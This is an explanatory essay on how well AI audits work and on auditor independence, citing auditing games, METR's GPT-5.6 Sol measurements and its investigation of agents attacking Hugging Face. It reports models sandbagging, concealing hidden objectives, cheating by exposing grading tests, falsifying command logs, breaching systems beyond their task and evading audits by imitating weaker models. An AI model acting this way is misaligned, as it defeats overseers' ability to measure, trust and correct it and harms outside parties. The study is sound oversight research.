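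Many models can also tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company that keeps its weights private did better than its predecessors.

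A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. If it does, it might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Auditors can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but those remarks are an unreliable guide to whether it recognises the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so an auditor who counted only those mentions would have concluded that awareness was declining.

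METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. It agreed with much of the report, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected there was more.

Apollo's warning about developers who train against audits applies here, because such training may remove the symptom that a test detects and leave the fault. The AuditBench team did this deliberately. Their models had hidden behaviours and often disclosed them when asked, so the researchers collected the questions that led to disclosure and trained the models to give unrevealing answers. The models then disclosed the behaviours much less often, even in reply to questions that the training hadn't included, but they still had them. A developer who tested for hidden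 behaviours only by asking about them would have counted the training as a success.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour and also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. The paper recommends that auditors report this uncertainty with their results and make narrower claims.

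Finally, test results go out of date when the developer changes the system. After retraining, 300 clean runs on the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but how much depends on what the developer changed, and the rule of three doesn't account for those changes.

### Experiments with planted faults

Nobody knows what share of real faults auditors miss, because nobody has a list of them all. To work around this, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. They call these experiments auditing games.

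*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known auditing game. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, instead of doing what its designers wanted, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. This is encouraging because the model had been trained to hide it. But the game covered only one model with one fault, and the teams knew it was a game. The researchers also didn't include models that had no hidden objective but were designed to look suspicious, so the game didn't test for false alarms.

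The UK AI Security Institute's team did include such decoys in the game that Taylor and colleagues describe. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three didn't sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations, but it couldn't train the models.

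The blue team classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. A developer who acted on these verdicts would have held back three honest models and released one that was hiding its abilities. The red team defeated the black-box methods by training the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look like ordinary incompetence. Methods that read activations did better, but the distracting habits caused false alarms with those methods too.

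In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. But the team still got only two of the five right, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. The technique was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers start using it now to remove sandbagging.

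This game was probably harder than most real audits. The red team trained its models to deceive, as a malicious developer might, and a fault that arises by accident may be less well hidden. One blue team and a handful of models are also too few for a reliable estimate of the detection rate. Still, the experiment shows that competent people with several weeks of combined work can do worse than chance against a determined opponent.

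In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses to audit models before release. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and correctly cleared two harmless ones. This was a relatively easy test because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Treutlein and colleagues draw the suitably limited conclusion that Anthropic's audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

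AuditBench tests many more models, on cases that fall between these. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, which range from constant flattery to a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions each model, then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second AI model to write many varied openings, has the target continue each as plain text outside the usual chat format, and gives the auditor all the results.

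The target model's training affected the auditor's success even more than the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from examples and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, the auditor did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with conversation alone.

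These results complicate the case for white-box access. Tools that read or altered a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models, but they never did as well as the best black-box tools, and on average they made results worse on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Often the tools produced evidence that the auditor didn't understand. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A tool for reading its activations pointed to the format of programming-contest inputs and outputs, but the auditing agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. Access to a model's internals is of little use to an auditor who can't interpret them, though access to training did let Taylor's blue team recover the hidden abilities.

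An earlier automated auditor from Anthropic found seven of ten planted behaviours in 2025. Detection rates in these experiments range from 22% to 70% because the models, tools and scoring rules differed, so none of the figures is a general detection rate for AI audits. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave visible traces.

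### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes an auditor can't tell what a test has measured. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

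METR calculated the result three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is over five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative for METR.

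Repeating the same tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which row to believe. When a model cheats on a task, the auditor doesn't learn whether the model could have solved it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, and counting it as a success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at software engineering. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

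It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but this evidence is weaker than a measurement, because the scores came from the developer and the trend is a reliable guide only if this model was not a large departure from earlier ones.

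METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed and reported related incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but it makes a clean record hard to interpret, since the model could be safe or could be hiding its misconduct well. METR said that telling the two apart would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

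### The Hugging Face investigation

About two weeks after METR published those figures, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows in unusual detail what outsiders can learn after such an incident. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

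The attack grew out of a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

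The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which indicated that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be graded, not to steal the answers. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had generated.

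The agents also learned to falsify the records of commands they had run. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries, all apparently small trials. The investigators searched for agents that had thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. ExploitGym's scores could not have shown any of this, because they record only whether an agent passed.

The records the investigators received limited what they could find. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and soon added about 200, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR suspected that these covered only a minority of the activity. To check, it took 15 messages about the attack, looked for the agents that wrote them, and found three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited the team back. On the third visit, the investigators received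 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They already had some of these, so their total came to about 1,300. They drew 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and found a likely author for six more.

The investigators discovered the successful falsification only on that third visit, and would have missed it if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. OpenAI deserves credit for asking them back twice, but the investigators' own check on their data showed how much was missing. An auditor who receives a selection of records and can't test whether it is complete can't tell a minor incident from a small sample of a large one.

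The three investigators couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to present events from the attackers' point of view. One described a misleading request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

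METR was therefore using one of the models under investigation to investigate the incident. It didn't catch the agents lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. Without the agents, it could not have covered nearly as much material in six days.

METR expected that careful human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. But people find this work difficult too. In an experiment described in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had trouble finding deliberate sabotage in records of AI research, even though they had an AI-written audit to start from and knew that half of the records contained sabotage.

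METR acknowledged the limits of what it could establish. Its searches might have missed more skilful falsification. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents had gained control of further OpenAI systems. They could therefore have altered the board, though METR thought this unlikely. METR never learned why many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It also couldn't question the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

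The agreed scope excluded how training had produced this behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. The investigators could explain this attack in detail but say little about the chance of another. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Both kinds of access would help answer the excluded questions.

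### Whether imperfect audits add up

People who favour auditing can accept these limits and reply that an imperfect audit is better than none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain serious fault. An auditor would miss the fault 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the fault falls to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%.

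The audit has more than halved the risk that a model approved for release has this fault. A second auditor might reduce it further. How far depends on whether the second auditor catches the faults that the first one missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if first missed)

Two audits that each miss 40% of problems will together miss 16% if their errors are independent. If they use the same tests and make the same errors, the second audit finds nothing new and they still miss 40%.

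| Chance that the second auditor misses what the first missed | Faults both miss | Chance of a fault after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent errors) | 16% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 28% | 3.0% |
| 100% (same errors) | 40% | 4.3% |

AuditBench provides some evidence that different methods miss different things. One of its tools gave the auditor, an AI agent, summaries of conversations that another program, Petri, had already held with the model. The auditor identified models that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. Overall it did slightly worse with the summaries, because it relied on them and asked far fewer questions of its own. Human auditors may well make the same mistake. These results suggest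 that a second auditor should do some work before reading the first auditor's report.

Auditors' errors are less likely to be independent when a model conceals its faults. A model that recognises one auditor's test will probably recognise another's, and if it behaves well in both, both auditors will make the same error, even if they asked very different questions. Redwood Research argues that many current alignment tests share weaknesses, so even a large collection of them adds little assurance. The AuditBench results also suggest this, since none of the added tools improved the success rate on the hardest models by more than about two percentage points.

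The calculation also assumed that auditors never raise false alarms, but Taylor's blue team accused every honest model it examined. A developer who receives many false alarms will waste time on them and may start to ignore real ones. So the case for imperfect audits is strongest for ordinary faults, which a model doesn't hide and an auditor can confirm by repeating the test.

For hidden faults, Redwood suggests measuring how well a model can evade an audit and using the result to decide how much weight to give a pass. Good behaviour in tests is stronger evidence if the model is plainly incapable of misleading its auditors. However, a model good enough at sandbagging could also deliberately do badly on the test of its ability to evade audits.

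## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who has recognised a fault still has to report it. If the developer chose the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, a harsh report may cost the auditor money. The auditor knows this even if the developer never offers a bribe or complains.

Accountants, credit-rating agencies and factory inspectors face the same conflict of interest, and researchers have measured its effects in several of these trades. The evidence on AI auditing is more limited and comes mostly from auditors' own accounts of how they work.

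### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to play it down. Let q be the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client, and F the future fees that the client would have paid. Let p be the chance that someone later exposes a lenient report, and C the cost of exposure to the auditor, including fines, a lost licence and lost business elsewhere. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when

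q × F > p × C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing a client by 0.6, and that the client is worth $5 million in future fees. Honesty then costs the auditor an expected $3 million. If a lenient report has a 0.05 chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $20 million, leniency costs an expected $1 million. A back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the audit, might raise the chance of exposure to 0.25 and the expected cost of leniency to $5 million. The auditor does better to be honest when the chance of exposure is above 0.15.

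Changes to the other three quantities can have the same effect:

| Change | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | $1m | Leniency |
| Back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 0.25 | $3m | $5m | Honesty |
| Someone other than the developer picks the auditor, so q falls to 0.1 | $0.5m | $1m | Honesty |
| The auditor must soon hand over to another, so F falls to $1m | $0.6m | $1m | Honesty |
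| Legal liability raises the cost of exposure to $80m | $3m | $4m | Honesty |

The inequality leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when dishonesty would be more profitable. It also leaves out self-deception. An auditor who depends on a client may come to find the client's explanations convincing, and AI audits involve many judgements where this could happen. METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, one for each way of treating the model's cheating, but an auditor eager to please the client could have published only the lowest and sincerely defended it.

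### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

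The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

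Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things there:

- *Assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
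- *Payment.* Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit.
- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges never audited plants of this class themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors.
- *Bonuses.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

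The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of those plants without telling the auditors.

Where plants hired their own auditors, the reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in back-checks. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of readings in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

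The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The reform therefore worked by changing what the same firms reported, not just by attracting honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, while 14% of back-check readings fell there.

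About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Plants probably cleaned up where a truthful report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

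The size of this effect is uncertain. A few comparison plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues valued the benefits at $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

The researchers also couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that part. They expected each change to be weak alone. An auditor can still profit from a reputation for leniency if firms choose their auditors, and can accept a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody does back-checks.

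Gujarat's regulator approved the new approach in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

The policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, arguing that anyone could have predicted that auditors would do better if the audited firms didn't choose and pay them. Some Indian states, the blogger added, already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The objection is fair as far as the direction of the result goes, but it took a study to measure the size of the change and to show that plants would respond by polluting less. The blogger also credited the study with giving reformers the evidence to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

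### What carries over to AI

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, and the finding that the same auditors report differently when their incentives change also applies. Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a technician could return within days, take the same kind of sample from the same pipe and compare the two readings. The nearest equivalent in AI is to rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, or to have someone else read a random sample of the transcripts behind a finding.

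Many of an AI auditor's conclusions are judgements, such as that a company's monitoring is adequate. Two honest auditors may disagree about such judgements, so a discrepancy between an audit and its back-check is weak evidence of dishonesty. The back-checker also needs the same access as the original auditor, which currently only the developer can grant. Because few people can do the work, back-checkers may also know the auditors well. METR lists Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's investigator in the Hugging Face case, among its technical staff.

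Small numbers also weaken random checks. If each falsified audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of facing at least one:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

An auditor who falsifies three audits has only a 49% chance of being caught. Raising that to 89% would require back-checking more than half of the audits.

Random assignment achieves less when only a few organisations can audit a frontier developer. It would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient of them, but a new auditor might spend weeks learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year when auditors need such start-up time. They also think reputation may discipline auditors better in a concentrated market, but add that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight.

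Gujarat's regulator also had powers that make an audit hard to avoid. It could close a plant that failed to submit one.

### Credit ratings and factory inspections

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts for a larger F. They also cite a 2011 study of a single agency by Griffin and Tang. The agency's surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

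More competition among credit rating agencies doesn't necessarily improve ratings. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the rise of Fitch in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default, though other changes in the same years may have contributed. Similarly, a larger supply of AI auditors may not raise standards by itself, because new entrants may compete on leniency if developers choose their own auditors.

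Familiarity between auditor and client also seems to affect what auditors report. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when the individual auditor had been there before. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also reported fewer. These are correlations, and a factory may have improved between visits, but they suggest looking at who is on the audit team as well as which organisation sent it.

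### The AI auditing market

AI auditors still have only a handful of possible clients, a weakness Apollo admitted in 2023. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR has tried to keep money out of its relationships with AI developers. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Newmoney, a Greek business site drawing on CNBC's reporting, reports that METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in funding for 2024.

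METR does accept free use of developers' models, and METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided it. This free use isn't income, but METR relied on it heavily in the Hugging Face investigation. Developers can withdraw it, along with access to unreleased models and internal records. For an auditor that takes no fees, F in the inequality is the value of the developer's continued cooperation.

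METR has acknowledged, with unusual candor, that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced its Frontier Risk Report. It let companies withdraw silently before they had approved the use of their private information, set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment.

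METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice. But readers can't tell whether a more independent auditor would have pursued those claims until it could defend them. The bigger problem is that a company with bad results could withdraw from the report without readers knowing.

Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Each member of Transluce's embedded staff needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will handle a company's secrets, but a company could also use this power to turn away a researcher known for harsh reports.

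Outside the pilot, Transluce wants to earn more revenue. Its appeal for donations, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, puts earned revenue at about 20% of its funding and describes a plan to turn it into a sustainable business. Transluce argues that donations let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives point elsewhere. That is a sensible reason to donate, but it also means the group's independence could weaken if donations fell and its business grew.

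AVERI, which campaigns for frontier AI auditing, accepts gifts from employees of leading AI companies, which METR would refuse. These gifts are part of the $7.5 million it has raised. Brundage sees them as a sign that insiders want more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He may be right, but the employees may also own shares in the companies whose audits AVERI hopes to shape. Another AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurance firm that could gain business if audits became common.

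Some organisations accept developers' money directly. Newmoney reports that Anthropic is paying Faculty to test its safeguards and evaluate its models' behaviour, because it considers the work urgent. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, states in *We are committed to transparency* that it caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual revenue, and that it has turned down contracts that would restrict its right to publish. A cap like this weakens the incentive to please a client but doesn't remove it, because the organisation would keep at least 90% of its income if every such developer stopped paying.

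Philanthropists can have conflicts of interest too. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* claims that the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, is Jaan Tallinn, who also led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, so the newsletter doesn't conclude that the ratings simply favor Anthropic.

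Rules about an organisation's funding don't cover its employees' career plans. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's head, Barnes, explains that METR needs people who could otherwise work at frontier developers, so it has to compete with those companies to hire them. Some auditors used to work at a developer, as Brundage did at OpenAI, and they are valuable because they know where to look for problems. But an auditor who hopes to join a developer later has a personal reason not to offend it, whoever pays their current salary.

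Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, points out that auditors have few resources compared with the large AI companies. According to Newmoney, he warns that auditors may fear losing future work if they publish negative findings.

### Changing the incentives

If a regulator chooses the auditor, the developer can't dismiss the auditor for a harsh report. The regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random, and let developers object only for stated reasons, such as an auditor's work for a rival. For this to work, the regulator must be able to judge who is qualified, and the law must require developers to give the chosen auditor access. Otherwise, a developer could block an auditor by refusing access.

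Licensing is a weaker version of the same idea. Fathom, a non-profit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license independent bodies to check AI companies against safety standards, and the FRONTIER Act takes up the proposal. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that government oversight would keep auditors from becoming financially dependent on the companies and approving their systems without proper scrutiny. But a developer that may choose among licensed auditors can still look for a lenient one. A licence also deters false reports only if someone checks the auditors' work. Gujarat's auditors falsified more than a quarter of their readings even though they all held certificates that the regulator could withdraw.

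Pooled fees would break the direct link between the developer's payment and the auditor's report. Anthropic has proposed that pooled or public money should fund independent evaluation in the long run. In one version, each developer would pay a levy in proportion to its revenue or computing power, and auditors would receive a fixed fee from the pool whatever they found. The pool wouldn't achieve much if developers could still choose which auditor received the fee. Developers also shouldn't run the pool together, since they might agree to withhold money from an auditor they all disliked.

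Rotation makes each client worth less to the auditor, because the work will soon end anyway. The factory study gives some reason to rotate the people on an audit team, even if the organisation stays. But Gujarat's three-year limit on each auditing firm didn't keep reports honest. A firm that must leave one plant still wants the next one to hire it. Rotation also discards the knowledge an auditor builds up, as METR and Redwood did over their three visits to OpenAI. In the United States, three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of mandatory rotation for company accountants, but the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley reforms left it out.

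Accreditation means that an outside body checks an auditor's competence and procedures. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the September White House accord left a gap by calling for independent assessments without defining independence or specifying who may carry them out. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. The article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would gain if customers or governments insisted on accreditation. The AI Underwriting Company has a similar interest because it and an accountants' association now jointly offer a combination of security examinations and certification of AI agents.

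Desai's proposals on disclosure and quality review would be useful despite that interest. She also acknowledges that assurance professionals and technical evaluators each lack some of the other's skills. But expensive accreditation could exclude the small research groups that currently do much of the technical work, and an accredited auditor would still depend on the client's fees.

Desai also warns against letting a firm assess safeguards that it helped to design. This could easily happen under a proposal in *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) for mandatory audits by professional auditors under government oversight. In the proposal's example, an auditor discovers that an insurer's AI system overcharges some neighbourhoods because it relies on outdated data, then plans the repair and introduces new controls. If the same auditor returns the following year, it will be judging its own work.

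Liability would let people who relied on a false report sue the auditor. This gives the auditor more to lose if the report is found to be false, but it can't pay more than it has. A $20 million judgment would bankrupt an organisation the size of AVERI, so the threat of an $80 million judgment would deter it no further. Insurance could cover the claim, but the auditor would then bear less of the loss. Liability also deters little when a false report is unlikely to be discovered, as it is when the evidence stays inside the developer. Auditors who fear lawsuits may also qualify every conclusion so heavily that nobody could rely on it.

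## How audits change what developers do

Audits can change a developer's behavior in two ways. The developer may fix a fault the auditor finds, or may take more care beforehand because it expects to be audited.

Correction is easier to observe than deterrence because researchers can compare a system before and after a finding. Deterrence prevents the fault, so there is no finding. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who expect an audit with similar people who don't. Nobody has done this with frontier developers, and the best experiments studied road projects in Indonesia and factories in India.

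### Repeated attempts at a safe system

Apollo Research argued that an auditor who catches a misaligned system before release gives the developer another chance to make it safe. It expected the benefit to extend beyond that system, because developers who could reliably measure whether a model deceives people could try several training methods and keep the ones that reduce deception. Apollo also argued that audits are worthwhile even if they catch only some faults.

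How much another attempt is worth depends on how often attempts succeed. Suppose each attempt produces a safe system with probability s. The auditor catches an unsafe system with probability d and never rejects a safe one, and the developer keeps trying until a system passes. The chance that the released system is unsafe is then

(1 − s)(1 − d) / [s + (1 − s)(1 − d)].

The table uses an auditor who catches 60% of unsafe systems. It gives the chance that the developer releases an unsafe one.

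| Chance that an attempt is safe | No audit | Developer retries until a system passes | Developer gives up after one failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 36% |

If half the attempts produce a safe system, the audit reduces the risk considerably even with unlimited retries. If only one attempt in ten does, retrying undoes most of the benefit, because each new attempt may produce an unsafe system that the auditor misses. Giving up after the first failed audit would be much safer, but the developer would often have nothing to release.

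The calculation assumes that the developer learns nothing from a failed audit. If the developer finds and removes the cause, s rises with each attempt and Apollo's argument holds. If it only adjusts the model until the test stops detecting the fault, d falls. Apollo conceded that auditors could tell a developer that a system had behaved unsafely, but usually not how to make it safe.

### A public audit of face-analysis software

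The best-known evidence that an AI audit led to corrections comes from an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results and then published them with the companies' names.

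Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, describe what happened next. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. In August 2018 the researchers repeated the test and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
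|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The pattern suggests that public naming made a difference. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so those products may also have been improving. The companies in the first audit weren't a random sample, and Microsoft might have released a better version that year even without the audit. All three named companies improved most on the group the audit had singled out, which makes coincidence less likely, though that group also had the most room to improve.

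The repeat test also provided a check on the companies' own claims. IBM had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, measured on its own set of photographs, but the researchers measured 17.0%. Differences in the photographs and settings may explain some of the gap, but a customer who relied on IBM's announcement would have expected a much more accurate product. The researchers needed only black-box access to find this gap, whereas checking a frontier developer's internal monitoring would be harder.

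Naming a company in an audit doesn't always change what it does. When the second audit named Amazon, the company publicly disputed the results and how the researchers had tested its product.

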